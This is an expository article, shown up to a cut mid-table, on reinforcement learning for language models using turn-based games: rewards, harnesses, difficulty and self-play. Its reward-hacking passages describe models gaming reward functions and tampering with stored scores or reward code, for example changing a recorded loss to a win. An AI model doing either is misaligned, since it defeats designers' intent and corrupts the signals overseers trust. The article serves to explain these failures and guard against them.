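# Training language models by reinforcement learning on turn-based games: rewards, difficulty and reward hacking

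## Games, rewards and reinforcement learning: the background

A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, and it gets most of its abilities from learning to predict text that people have written. In reinforcement learning, the model tries something and gets a number, called the reward, for how well it did. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Turn-based games suit this because the program that applies a game's rules can also determine who won, so nobody has to grade the play by hand. Since 2023 researchers have trained language models this way on text worlds, card games and games of hidden roles. However, the model learns very little from a game it always wins or always loses, and it can sometimes find a way to earn reward without playing well.

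### One small game

In one example game, two players take turns removing one or two sticks from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last stick wins. A language model moves first, against an opponent that picks its moves at random.

The *environment* is the program that the model acts in. The *game engine* is the part of the environment that applies the rules and determines who has won. The *state* of the game at the start is five sticks, with the model to move. The *observation* is what the model reads, which might be the line "There are five sticks. Take one or two." Here the observation contains the whole state, but in poker it would leave out the other players' cards. The model's reply is its *action*.

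A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is already a policy because it gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) calculated the probability of a command such as "turn left" by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces.

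One play of the game from start to end is an *episode*, and an episode sampled for training is a *rollout*. The engine gives a *reward* of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and no other rewards. The total reward of an episode is its *return*, which in this game is 1 or 0.

### How results change the moves

If the untrained model also moves at random, it wins about 56% of its games. It wins 75% of the games it opens by taking two sticks, because that leaves three, and a player who leaves three can always win with careful play. When it opens by taking one stick, it wins only 37.5%. The training procedure receives only the results of single games, not these percentages, and many of the won games began with the worse move.

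Policy-gradient methods deal with this by brute repetition. The oldest of the standard ones, REINFORCE, dates from 1992, and Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat it as the foundation for the later ones. After each episode the procedure works out, for every action the model took, which small change to the model's internal numbers would have made that action more likely. It then makes that change, in proportion to how well the episode went:

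change in parameters = step size × (return − baseline) × gradient of log π(action | situation)

Here π is the policy, and the gradient is the direction of change that raises the action's probability fastest. The *baseline* is the expected return, which is 0.56 in the sticks game. The *advantage* is the return minus the baseline, or how much better the episode went than expected. A win has an advantage of +0.44, which makes its moves more likely, while a loss has an advantage of −0.56, which makes its moves less likely. Over many games, opening with two sticks has an average advantage of about +0.19 and opening with one has about −0.19, so the policy gradually favours the better opening even though single games often change it in the wrong direction.

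Without a baseline, wins would reinforce the moves that led to them and losses would produce no update, but the policy would still move in the right direction on average. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that a baseline independent of the action taken changes the variance of the update but not its expected value. In the sticks game, if a single parameter sets the odds of the opening move, the baseline cuts the variance of each update to that parameter by 60%. The baseline has to change as the model improves. Once the model wins every game, the expected return is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the model can learn nothing more from that opponent.

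In practice nobody knows the expected return in advance. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm for language models, trains a second network to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead runs several rollouts from the same starting point and compares each rollout's return with the group's average.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, used GRPO on hidden-role games. They played each deal eight times, compared the eight results, and gave every turn in an episode the same advantage. This is crude because a blunder in a won game is reinforced as much as the move that won it. Working out which actions deserve credit for a later result is called the *credit assignment problem*. With one reward per game, the basic method can only address it by playing more games.

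### Rewards a program can check

A *verifiable reward* is one that a program computes from the outcome, with no human or model judging it. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for language models, although the idea is as old as game-playing programs.

The main alternative is a reward learned from human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and learned the reward from their choices. The tasks were Atari games and simulated robots, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Applied to language models, the same approach became reinforcement learning from human feedback. It can reward qualities that no simple program can measure, such as a helpful tone. But the network that computes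 the reward, called the *reward model*, only approximates what people want, and a heavily trained policy tends to find where the approximation is wrong.

The Chinese company DeepSeek kept learned rewards out of its reasoning training because of the risk of reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the rewards it used instead. For mathematics, the company compared the model's final answer, written in a fixed format, with the known one, and for code it ran the program against test cases. During this training, the first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek did use learned preference rewards for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

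Mathematics and code came first because both fields already had many problems with known answers or ready-made tests, and checking an answer takes little time. The tasks also take only one turn. The model reads a problem and writes an answer, and the episode ends.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a checkable reward is less noisy than a learned one but may rarely be positive, and that it usually captures only a narrow notion of quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which lists a game's win or loss among the verifiable outcomes, is more optimistic. It argues that without a reward model there is no flawed reward model to exploit, and that the only remaining failure is an answer that passes the check without being right. But *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) expects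 models to produce such answers, which then fail to generalise. Checking the outcome with a program removes the errors of a learned judge, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen outcome or a bug in the program.

### What games add

Unlike a mathematics problem, a game continues after the model's first reply. In Zhang and colleagues' formal account, an episode in conventional reinforcement learning for language models has length one, while an agent in an environment acts repeatedly and each action affects what it faces next.

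Consequences therefore arrive late. In text adventures, where the player types commands and reads what happens, *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) puts the usual rate at one positive reward every 10 to 20 steps, even for a player who makes no mistakes. Flipping a switch may have no visible effect but still be essential for finishing the game. These games also hide information. A player who finds a locked blue chest needs to remember whether there was a blue key three rooms ago, because the current description won't mention it.

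A mathematics problem has a fixed difficulty, but a game's difficulty depends on the opponent, which can be weak, strong, or even a copy of the model in training (*self-play*). A model trained against one opponent may learn that opponent's habits instead of the game. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against a larger one, Gemma-3-27B. On the games used in training, reinforcement learning raised its win rate against Gemma from 57% to 81%. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played in training, its win rate rose from 46% to 57%. Some of what it learned was therefore about the game, but much of it was probably specific to playing Gemma.

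Last, the supply of positions can be unlimited. *Procedural generation* means using a program to make new task instances from a random seed and a set of difficulty parameters. Unlike a fixed collection of competition problems, a maze generator can keep producing new instances. But more positions don't always give a model more to learn. From a million piles of sticks, it can learn only one strategy, which is to leave the opponent a multiple of three.

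### From Atari to language models

Games were a testing ground for artificial intelligence long before language models. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with the chess and checkers programs of the 1950s, which worked from explicit rules. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) gave researchers one interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games, and by 2015 neural networks were learning to play such games from screen pixels. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that the games appealed to researchers because they were varied, challenging for people, and made by an independent party, so experimenters could not design them to favour a particular method. The Go program AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero then combined self-play with search through possible moves.

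Text games added language to reinforcement learning. TextWorld, a Microsoft tool from 2018, generates games in which the researcher sets the number of rooms and objects and the length of the quest. Jericho instead connected learning programs to adventures written by people, such as *Zork*, and used the game's own score as the reward. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues calculated in *Interactive Fiction Games* (2019) that a vocabulary of 700 words allows 240 billion four-word commands, nearly all of them useless. Their best agent averaged only 10.7% of the maximum score across 32 games, against 1.8% for random commands, even though the environment told it which commands would change anything. These agents were small networks that learned one game at a time and had none of a modern language model's general knowledge, so they had to learn even to look for a key when a chest was locked.

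A rising training score is weak evidence that an agent has learned a game, because the agent may have memorised the levels it trained on. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games with generated levels, and tested agents on levels they had not trained on. The agents, which played from pixels, did far better on the levels they had practised. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do equally well on new ones. When the researchers trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, most looked competent on the first several, but testing them on levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

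Researchers began training language models on these games in 2023. Carta and colleagues trained Flan-T5 (780 million parameters) in a grid world described in text, where it used six commands to carry out an instruction. The reward came from the environment rather than a learned judge, so it was a verifiable reward more than a year before *Tulu 3* popularised the term. *LMRL Gym* (2023) followed with eight multi-turn tasks, a mix of text games and dialogues. Researchers also began using the older text games to test language models. *BALROG* (2024) uses TextWorld games whose difficulty depends on the number of rooms and obstacles, and *TALES* (2025) includes 54 Jericho titles.

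Researchers also worry that language models memorise the games they are trained on. In He and colleagues' main run, Qwen3-4B rose from 39% to 54% on three hidden-role games that were not part of training. A repeat run with the same recipe reached 51% on those games after 60 training steps but fell to 38% by step 180, even though it reached 81% on the training games. Test designers now also withhold the rules. Luo and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-3, in which current models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 play unfamiliar games without written instructions and must work out the goal themselves.

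### Gaming the reward and tampering with it

*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides it into two forms by where the loophole is.

In *reward gaming*, the process that computes the reward works as built but rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose the designer of the sticks game wants fewer garbled replies, so gives one point for every legal move as well as one for winning, and enlarges the pile to fifty. Perfect play wins in 17 moves and scores 18 points. Taking a single stick every time extends the game to about 20 moves against a random opponent, so it scores more on average even if it loses. Real cases are similar. In the racing game CoastRunners, for example, a boat circled for bonus points instead of finishing. Learned rewards have the same weakness. Leike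 and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent on it, and the reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed.

In *reward tampering*, the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. It might alter the code that computes the reward, the observation that the code relies on, or the result stored in memory. In the sticks game, a model with access to the computer's files could change the stored result from a loss to a win. Leike and colleagues give the example of *Super Mario World*, which has a flaw that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game and so, in theory, write a higher score directly. In 2018 they considered such cases somewhat contrived. They are less contrived when the agent has more access, for example when a model can run commands on the same machine as the game engine instead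 of only sending it "one" or "two".

The distinction matters mainly because the repairs differ. Gaming requires a better reward function, while tampering requires stronger protection of the software and hardware around it, since no improvement to the scoring rule will help if the agent can overwrite the score. Neither label settles whether a surprising strategy is a hack. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked wrong to human experts but turned the game in its favour, and a filter that punished everything unexpected would have punished that move.

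## How a game engine supplies observations and rewards

In the sticks game, the model could reply with a single word. In practice, language models usually write some reasoning first, often mention several moves, and sometimes never choose one. Environments therefore put a layer of code, called the *harness*, between the model and the game engine. The harness builds the prompt, keeps the history and extracts the move from the model's text. The harness and the engine together determine what the model can learn and how well it appears to play.

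### A game of Wordle

In Wordle, the player has six tries to guess a hidden five-letter word. Verifiers, an open-source library for building environments, comes with a Wordle environment, and its documentation includes an example game in which the hidden word is STEAK.

The game starts with a reset. The engine picks the hidden word using a random seed, a number that fixes its random choices, and then describes the state in text without revealing the word. The harness adds instructions telling the model to think step by step and put its guess between two tags.

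The model's first reply includes a plan to test common vowels and consonants, followed by the guess CRANE. The harness extracts the tagged word and passes it to the engine, which checks that the guess is legal, compares it with STEAK and updates the state. The engine then returns a mark for each letter: G for the right letter in the right place, Y for a letter that belongs somewhere else, and a blank for a letter that isn't in the word. CRANE gets a Y for its A and another for its E. The harness adds these marks to the conversation, and the next turn begins. The marks rule out A in third place and E in last place, so the model tries STEAL, gets four Gs, and then guesses STEAK.

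| Guess | Marks | Guesses left | Score if the game stopped here |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE | – – Y – Y | 5 | 0.40 |
| STEAL | G G G G – | 4 | 1.00 |
| STEAK | G G G G G | game won | 1.53 |

This environment gives no reward during the game. Afterwards, its reward code reads the transcript and adds up four parts. A correct word earns 1, and a speed bonus adds 1 divided by the number of guesses. A player who hasn't found the word gets partial credit instead, at 0.2 for each G and 0.1 for each Y in the latest marks. Keeping to the format earns another 0.2. The example game therefore scores 1 + 0.33 + 0.2 = 1.53. (The documentation prints a total of 2.53, which doesn't match its own weights.)

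GRPO compares the rollouts in a group, which is only fair if they all face the same game. *Let LLMs Wander* (Fiorucci, 2026), a talk about training a small model on tic-tac-toe, describes using seeds to ensure this. One seed determines who starts, and the engine derives a new seed for each turn from that first seed and the board. Within a group, the opponent therefore always answers the same position with the same move. Hugging Face's tutorial notebook *OpenEnv Wordle with GRPO using TRL* compares games in pairs but resets the engine without passing a seed. Its code doesn't ensure that both games have the same hidden word, so the model could get credit for an easy word.

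The training update should apply only to text the model wrote. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore mask out the engine's text and attach each reward to the end of the command that produced it.

### Rewards at the end or at each step

The Wordle reward comes at the end of the game and includes partial credit for the final guess. A lost game that ends on STEAL scores higher than one that ends on CRANE, so the trainer can compare games even when the model never wins. The partial credit doesn't make losing preferable to winning, because the best loss gets 0.8 before the format bonus and the slowest win gets 1.17. However, it doesn't solve the credit assignment problem.

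An environment can also give a reward after every move, which usually speeds up learning. In *Agentick*, Berseth (2026) trained small neural networks, not language models, from scratch on 37 kinds of grid puzzle. After 500,000 steps per task and difficulty level, networks given frequent rewards scored 0.226 and those rewarded only at the end scored 0.074, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a strong hand-written program. Wang and Ammanabrolu found that rewards at every turn also sped up training for language models playing text games, but performance and stability depended heavily on the learning algorithm.

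As in the fifty-stick game, the model may collect step rewards instead of finishing. Suppose the Wordle environment gave partial credit after every guess and added it all up. After STEAL, the model could play SHEAR, even though CRANE has already ruled out the R. SHEAR would earn another 0.6 for its three correct letters, while the delay would reduce the speed bonus by only 0.08, so wasting a turn would increase the total reward. Rewarding the *change* in partial credit would remove this incentive, because going from STEAL to SHEAR would then earn −0.2.

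*RSPO* (2026), a training method for multi-turn tasks, aims to benefit from step rewards without making them the final policy's objective. It uses them to guide exploration and collect some of the episodes, but updates the final policy using only the outcome reward.

### Illegal and unreadable moves

Small models often make illegal moves, so the environment must define what happens when they do. Fiorucci's first version of tic-tac-toe treated an illegal move as an immediate loss. That gives the model a strong reason to play legally, but a weak model may rarely get far enough into a game to learn anything else. Fiorucci later let the game continue after an illegal move, with a flat penalty of 0.1 and a limit of eight turns. A player makes at most five moves in tic-tac-toe, so this limit leaves room for at least three illegal moves.

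*Mixture of Masters* (2026) trains chess models on single moves instead of whole games. Text that isn't a chess move scores −1, a well-formed but illegal move scores between −1 and 0 depending on how close it is to a legal one, and any legal move scores 1. A model that can't yet make legal moves can therefore still improve its score by getting closer to them. However, a legal move that loses the queen also scores 1, so the model has to learn good play from another part of the training.

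In other environments, an illegal action uses up a step and leaves the state unchanged. *MindTopo* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles for testing models, works this way and also treats an unreadable reply as an illegal action. It records failed connections to the model separately, so a network fault doesn't count as an illegal action.

The harness can also misread a legal move. In the Hugging Face notebook, the code for playing against the trained model first looks for a formatted guess and then for a word in square brackets. If it finds neither, it takes the first five characters of the reply, so it reads "Maybe STEAK" as the guess MAYBE. In the notebook's training code, an invalid guess sets the reward to 0, but the next valid guess overwrites that value, so an invalid guess only reduces the reward if it comes last.

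When the harness rejects a move, it usually reports the problem and prompts the model again. *LLM CHESS* (2025), which tests models that are already trained, responds to an unreadable reply with a list of the permitted actions and to an illegal move with an error that quotes the move and the position.

Such reports can backfire, at least with very small models. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, tested eight models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on Connect Four, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The experiment compared a bad move's probability before and after the history recorded that the model had tried it and failed. On average, the record made the move about four times as probable per *token*, the unit of text in which a model reads and writes. Nearly all of the effect came from the move's text in the history rather than the error message. The effect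 appeared for illegal moves but not for legal moves that lost the game. Four of the eight models showed it clearly, and one, Llama-3.2-1B, showed the opposite effect.

The average combines increases in the probability of moves the model had been unlikely to play with decreases for moves it had been about to play. Even so, when the models always chose their most probable text, they repeated 38% of the moves they had been about to play. Telling the models not to repeat the move had no effect. Deleting the failed attempt and asking again led to the most repetition, which makes sense because the prompt was then the same as before. Describing the failure without naming the move worked better, although not for every model.

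Gumaan didn't test larger models, so this may not apply to current ones. Frontier models also get stuck on illegal moves. Gumaan cites XiangqiBench, a Chinese chess test in which, under one set of conditions, rejected moves made up a third of all calls in failed trials, compared with about a fifteenth in successful ones. But that test didn't isolate the cause, and a model losing track of the board would also make more illegal moves.

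### Limits on turns

Most environments end an episode after a fixed number of turns, because a weak model may otherwise keep playing indefinitely and waste compute. If the limit is too low, the model rarely succeeds. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on TextWorld quests that take four commands to finish. With a limit of six commands, it completed 55% of them. Limits of 8, 12 and 16 raised this to 73%, 80% and 88%.

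They call the gains beyond eight commands marginal, which seems wrong for a rise of 15 percentage points. Some of that rise came from having more attempts rather than from learning, since the untrained model also improved from 9% to 17% over the same range. In a separate experiment on software repairs, raising the limits on both tool calls (from 10 to 40) and text increased a trained model's success rate from 3% to 22%.

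A turn limit can also let a model avoid the penalty for losing. Suppose a loss scores -1, an unfinished game scores 0, and illegal moves carry a flat penalty of 0.1. A model in a hopeless position then gets the highest reward by making illegal moves until it reaches the turn limit. Scoring a loss as 0, as in the sticks game, removes this incentive.

### Two collections of games

Both Wordle environments described above get their engine from TextArena, an open-source collection of text games. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 single-player, 47 two-player and 11 multi-player games, including Minesweeper, Hangman and tic-tac-toe. They all use the same loop, in which the environment reports whose turn it is and what that player can see, accepts a text reply, and reports whether the game is over. In the basic loop, rewards arrive only when the game closes. Researchers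 can change what the model sees by adding a wrapper, without rewriting the game. Some have planted bugs in TextArena games to test whether models exploit them.

TextArena also has an online leaderboard where models play each other and people. It has no fixed top score, since a better model can always rank higher. Guertler and colleagues note that the rankings depend on whether a model understands the rules and the reply format as well as on its skill at the games, and that some reasoning models reveal their own cards or secret roles during play.

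*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, September 2026) concentrates on spatial games for one player. It has 303 standard tasks, rebuilt from scratch, in six families: classic puzzles, grid navigation, dungeon exploration, survival, arcade games, and generated platform games and mazes. Each standard episode lasts at most 512 turns and has a return between −1 and 1. An invalid reply uses up a turn and does nothing. The same seed and actions always reproduce the same episode, including its random events. Another 59 extended tasks allow longer play: 57 adaptations of Atari games and the complete versions of NetHack and Craftax.

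The limit on returns made it practical for the developers to train one model on 100 tasks at once. GlyphBench's group-relative training does not rescale advantages, so games with larger rewards can have more influence on the model. The full Craftax game, for example, has a maximum reward of 226. Without the limit, an ordinary difference between two Craftax episodes could count for more than the difference between winning and losing a game with a reward of 1 for a win.

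A common range doesn't give games equal influence on the update, as Creus Castanyer and colleagues acknowledge. A game that gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss still has far more influence than one that gives 0.01 for each small advance. The bound limits how much a model can gain by collecting points in a loop, but a model that reaches the maximum that way gets the same return as one that plays properly.

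### Scores depend on what the model sees

The harness also determines how much of the past the model can use. In tic-tac-toe the current board is enough, but text adventures require a memory of earlier rooms. Keeping the whole conversation provides that memory but uses many tokens, because the model processes the history again on every turn. Before any training on GlyphBench's standard tasks, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 2.15 million prompt and reply tokens per episode, over about 73 turns. The stronger Qwen3.8-27B used 596,000, mainly because it finished in about 24 turns.

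The format of each observation matters too. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested this on the full Craftax game, in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights through nine floors. The pixel format shows the game as a picture. Craftax's native text lists each of the 99 visible cells by its coordinates, so a tree appears as an entry like "-2, -1: tree". GlyphBench's format shows the same cells as a grid of characters, with a legend and a status display.

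With the character grid, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.4% of the maximum reward, averaged over five episodes. Under the same rules and rewards, it reached 3.7% with pixels and 0.3%, or less than one point out of 226, with the native text. Someone who had tried only the native text would have concluded that Sol could hardly play Craftax. The grid also gave the highest average for the other two GPT-5.6 models in the test, Luna and Terra.

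Much of the difference probably arises because a grid shows which things are next to each other, whereas the model has to reconstruct the map from a list of coordinates. The formats also contain different information. The status display beside the grid gives the player's absolute position, which the native text omits, but the grid uses one symbol for both grass and path. Each format was tested for only five episodes, although the gap between 11.4% and 0.3% is very large.

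Other tests of finished models gave mostly similar results. In Berseth's grid puzzles, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.228 with a character grid and 0.181 with a description in sentences. In *VisGym* (2026), GPT-5 was often three to four times as successful with character drawings as with images. The exception was a matchstick-equation puzzle, where all models did much better with images, probably because the character drawings distorted the digits. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tried their format with five models on four games from BALROG. It raised the average score in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and game, left five unchanged and lowered three. A grid is therefore a sensible default for a spatial game, but not always the best choice.

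Next, the researchers kept the character grid and varied the harness. The basic harness gave the model instructions and the conversation so far. Guided Memory also gave it written advice for each floor, and kept a plan, a map of landmarks and a list of recent actions, which the model updated through separate calls. At high reasoning effort, Terra did better with Guided Memory, Sol did slightly better, and Luna did worse. With more reasoning, Sol levelled off near 11% in the basic harness but reached 15.8% with Guided Memory.

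GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4% in a single episode with Guided Memory and maximum reasoning effort. Sol scored 15.8% under the same settings, which is a fairer comparison than its 11.4% at lower effort. Astra looks far stronger, but one episode can't show how reliably it would repeat the result. The people who wrote the harness also supplied some of the strategy. For example, their advice for the first floor is to collect the listed equipment, then find the ladder and go down.

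A score therefore depends on the interface as well as the player, and training can change how much the interface matters. In Berseth's test, a harness that asked Qwen3.5-4B to reason before each move raised its score on character grids from 0.023 to 0.228. After training on 250,000 example moves made by hand-written programs, the model scored 0.447 without reasoning and 0.444 with it.

### What "verifiable" guarantees

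*The ultimate guide to RL environments* (Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiable rewards as "hard to game" but adds that they need a clear source of correct answers. A game engine provides that source. Anyone with the seed, the actions and the code can replay an episode and get the same return.

This guarantee holds only if the model can't tamper with the score. In the Hugging Face notebook, the model's only tool submits a guess. OpenEnv, the framework the notebook is built on, keeps the raw game state, the turn count and the last reward on a server.

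A protected and reproducible score shows that the program computed this outcome, but the program may still not encode the game its designer intended. The chess reward that gives full marks to any legal move is verifiable, and a Wordle reward for guessing SHEAR would be too.

The opponent is also part of the program. An early version of Fiorucci's tic-tac-toe environment used a perfect opponent written by Anthropic's model Claude. When several moves were equally good, it always chose the first free square among them. The engine recorded the results correctly, and the trained model got excellent evaluation scores. But the model had memorised that one opponent's pattern of play, and it played badly against Fiorucci.

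## What theory predicts about difficulty, self-play and reward seeking

Basic probability explains why a model stops learning from an opponent it always beats, and how much of the training still contributes to learning when it wins almost always or almost never. Theories of self-play and of how habits spread during training are harder to apply because language models rarely meet their assumptions.

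### When a group of rollouts teaches nothing

GRPO compares several rollouts from the same starting point. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AceGRPO*, use it to train models on machine-learning engineering, not games, but the formula is the same:

advantage of rollout i = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the return of rollout i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's returns, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model plays the five-stick game eight times and wins six. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each win has an advantage of +0.58 and each loss has an advantage of −1.73.

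If the model wins all eight games, every return equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if it loses all eight. Those games cost as much to play as any others, but the results don't change the policy. (GRPO often includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. That penalty still acts on such a group, but it contains no information about the game.)

If each rollout wins with probability p, independently of the others, then all G rollouts in a group win with probability p^G, and all lose with probability (1 − p)^G. In the remaining cases the group contains both wins and losses:

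chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Win probability p | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 | Reward variance p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 96% | 0.048 |
| 0.25 | 90% | nearly 100% | 0.188 |
| 0.50 | 99% | nearly 100% | 0.250 |
| 0.90 | 57% | 99.9% | 0.090 |
| 0.99 | 8% | 47% | 0.010 |

With eight rollouts per group, a model that wins 99% of its games learns nothing from about 92% of groups. Larger groups help, but 64 rollouts take eight times as much compute as eight.

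The formula applies to the win probability from a single starting position, so an average over many positions can be misleading. If a maze generator makes half its mazes trivial and the other half impossible, the model solves 50% of them overall but never produces a mixed group. It therefore learns nothing, even though the difficulty might look ideal from the success rate.

### Why middling difficulty helps

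The last column of the table gives the variance, which measures how much the reward varies. A reward of 1 or 0 equals its own square, so both the reward and its square have an average of p. The variance is the average of the squared reward minus the square of the average reward, so it equals p − p², or p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when the model wins half its games.

The variance of the reward limits how fast the model can improve. The gradient of the win probability equals the covariance between the reward and the gradient of log π, the quantity that REINFORCE uses to adjust the policy. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so when the reward hardly varies, a small change to the policy can hardly change the win rate, whatever the training algorithm. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026) credit Bae and colleagues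 with a formal result that expected improvement is greatest at intermediate difficulty, where success varies most.

However, high variance doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. A game decided by a fair coin has the maximum variance of 0.25, but training can't improve the model's results.

The best difficulty also depends on whether the trainer divides advantages by the standard deviation. If it only subtracts the mean, the average squared advantage shrinks along with p(1 − p). If it also divides, as in the formula above, the average squared advantage is almost exactly 1 in every mixed group, however lopsided the results. Difficulty then matters mainly because it affects how often groups are mixed. That frequency changes little between win rates of 25% and 75%, so a designer who uses the standard formula doesn't need to keep the win rate very close to one half.

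Cai and colleagues choose tasks by multiplying the standard deviation of a group's rewards by one minus the mean reward, which measures the room left for improvement. For a win-or-lose game, this product peaks at a win rate of 25%, so their rule would favour games somewhat harder than an even match. Training experiments can test whether a curriculum built on such a rule beats random sampling.

### What graded rewards change

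Partial credit, as in Wordle, makes mixed groups more common. If a game has several possible scores, and score k occurs with probability qₖ, the chance that a group contains at least two different scores is

1 − (q₁^G + q₂^G + …)

Suppose a model wins only 5% of its Wordle games, and its losses are split evenly among three levels of partial credit. With eight rollouts per group, partial credit reduces the chance that all eight get the same reward from 66% to about 0.03%, so the model gets an update from nearly every group.

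But most of those updates teach it to earn partial credit. Dividing by the standard deviation can make the problem worse, because it removes the difference in scale between a small gain and a large one. If seven games score 0.4 and the eighth scores 0.5, the eighth has an advantage of about +2.65. A single win among seven losses has the same advantage, so a slightly better final guess in one group counts as much as a win in another.

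Graded rewards can also help a strong model, which would otherwise get full marks every time. In Cai and colleagues' engineering tasks, the basic score is the share of human competitors that the model's submission beats. When a submission revises earlier work, they combine this score with the share of the remaining gap to 1 that the revision closes. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 closes half the gap, while going from 0.10 to 0.15 closes about 6%, so small improvements near the top still produce a noticeable difference in reward. A game designer could do something similar with the margin of victory, provided that a larger margin reflects better play.

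### What self-play guarantees

Self-play seems to solve the difficulty problem automatically. In a symmetric game without draws, a model playing a copy of itself wins half the time, and its opponent improves as the model improves. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, summarise a stronger result, that in certain two-player zero-sum games self-play is guaranteed to produce optimal policies, given enough model capacity and compute.

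Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is the average result each side can secure against any opponent, and an "optimal" policy here means one that secures it. In rock-paper-scissors, the optimal policy plays each move a third of the time and breaks even on average against everyone, including an opponent who always plays rock. A player who switched to always playing paper would beat that opponent every time but would become predictable. In theory, self-play therefore leads to a policy that no opponent can exploit, but that policy may not win as much as possible against weak opponents.

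Even this guarantee depends on the training algorithm. If each new version of a rock-paper-scissors player learns only the best reply to the previous version, it goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Algorithms that have the guarantee avoid such cycles, for example by averaging over past strategies. They also need to explore enough of the game to find better replies, and a language model that keeps playing the same few openings may not explore enough.

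The guarantee doesn't extend to cooperation. Two copies of a model can settle on a private convention that works between them but fails with other partners. Liao and colleagues point to earlier agents that invented uninterpretable ways of communicating during self-play.

The researchers tested language models on Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players negotiate over books, hats and balls that each values differently. They could make the game cooperative, partly competitive or zero-sum by changing how much of the other player's score they added to or subtracted from each player's own. In each round, they had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself and fine-tuned it on the transcripts with above-average scores, a simpler method than GRPO.

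Self-play helped greatly in the cooperative and partly competitive versions, but results were worst in the zero-sum version, the one with the theoretical guarantee. The model learned to reach valid agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4 over 100 games per version. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a few rounds of fine-tuning on filtered transcripts don't meet its assumptions, but it does show that the theorem is little help in predicting how an actual training run will go. GPT-3.5 was also a weak model by current standards, so the result is limited evidence about what newer models can learn this way.

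The experiment also shows why researchers need an outside opponent to measure progress. In a zero-sum game, one copy's gain is the other's loss, so the average self-play score stays at zero throughout training.

### Why self-play can also saturate

Tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly. Two copies of a model that have mastered it therefore get the same return in every game, and all their advantages are zero. The training signal weakens before that point. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and 95% of games are draws, with the rest split equally between wins and losses, a group of eight games contains different results only 34% of the time. The figure is the same for a model that wins 5% of its games against a fixed opponent.

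Games without draws can saturate as well. In the five-stick game, the first player always wins when both play perfectly. If a trainer compares games only within the same role, the returns don't vary. If it mixes the roles, the returns vary, but the model gets credit for moving first. Role-specific baselines are meant to correct this.

Hidden information and chance keep the returns varying, but this variation doesn't always help training. Two optimal rock-paper-scissors players still win and lose games, but neither can do better by changing its moves, so the updates are pure noise.

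In large games such as chess or Go, models are too far from perfect play for this to matter in practice. More likely, both copies become so predictable that they play nearly the same game each time. Their returns then stop varying, even though a different opponent might beat them easily.

### When a higher score stops meaning better play

The discussion so far has assumed that the reward measures what the designer wants. Often the program computes an *observed reward* that only approximates this goal, while a *hidden reward* would measure the goal itself. Training raises the observed reward, but its effect on the hidden reward depends on which policies the model reaches along the way.

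This can go wrong in the fifty-stick game, which gives an extra point for every legal move. Suppose the designer cares only about wins and a garbled reply loses the game at once.

| How the model plays | Average points | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves, with a fifth of replies garbled | 4 | 1% |
| Random legal moves | 17.5 | 50% |
| Always takes one stick | 20.7 | 40% |
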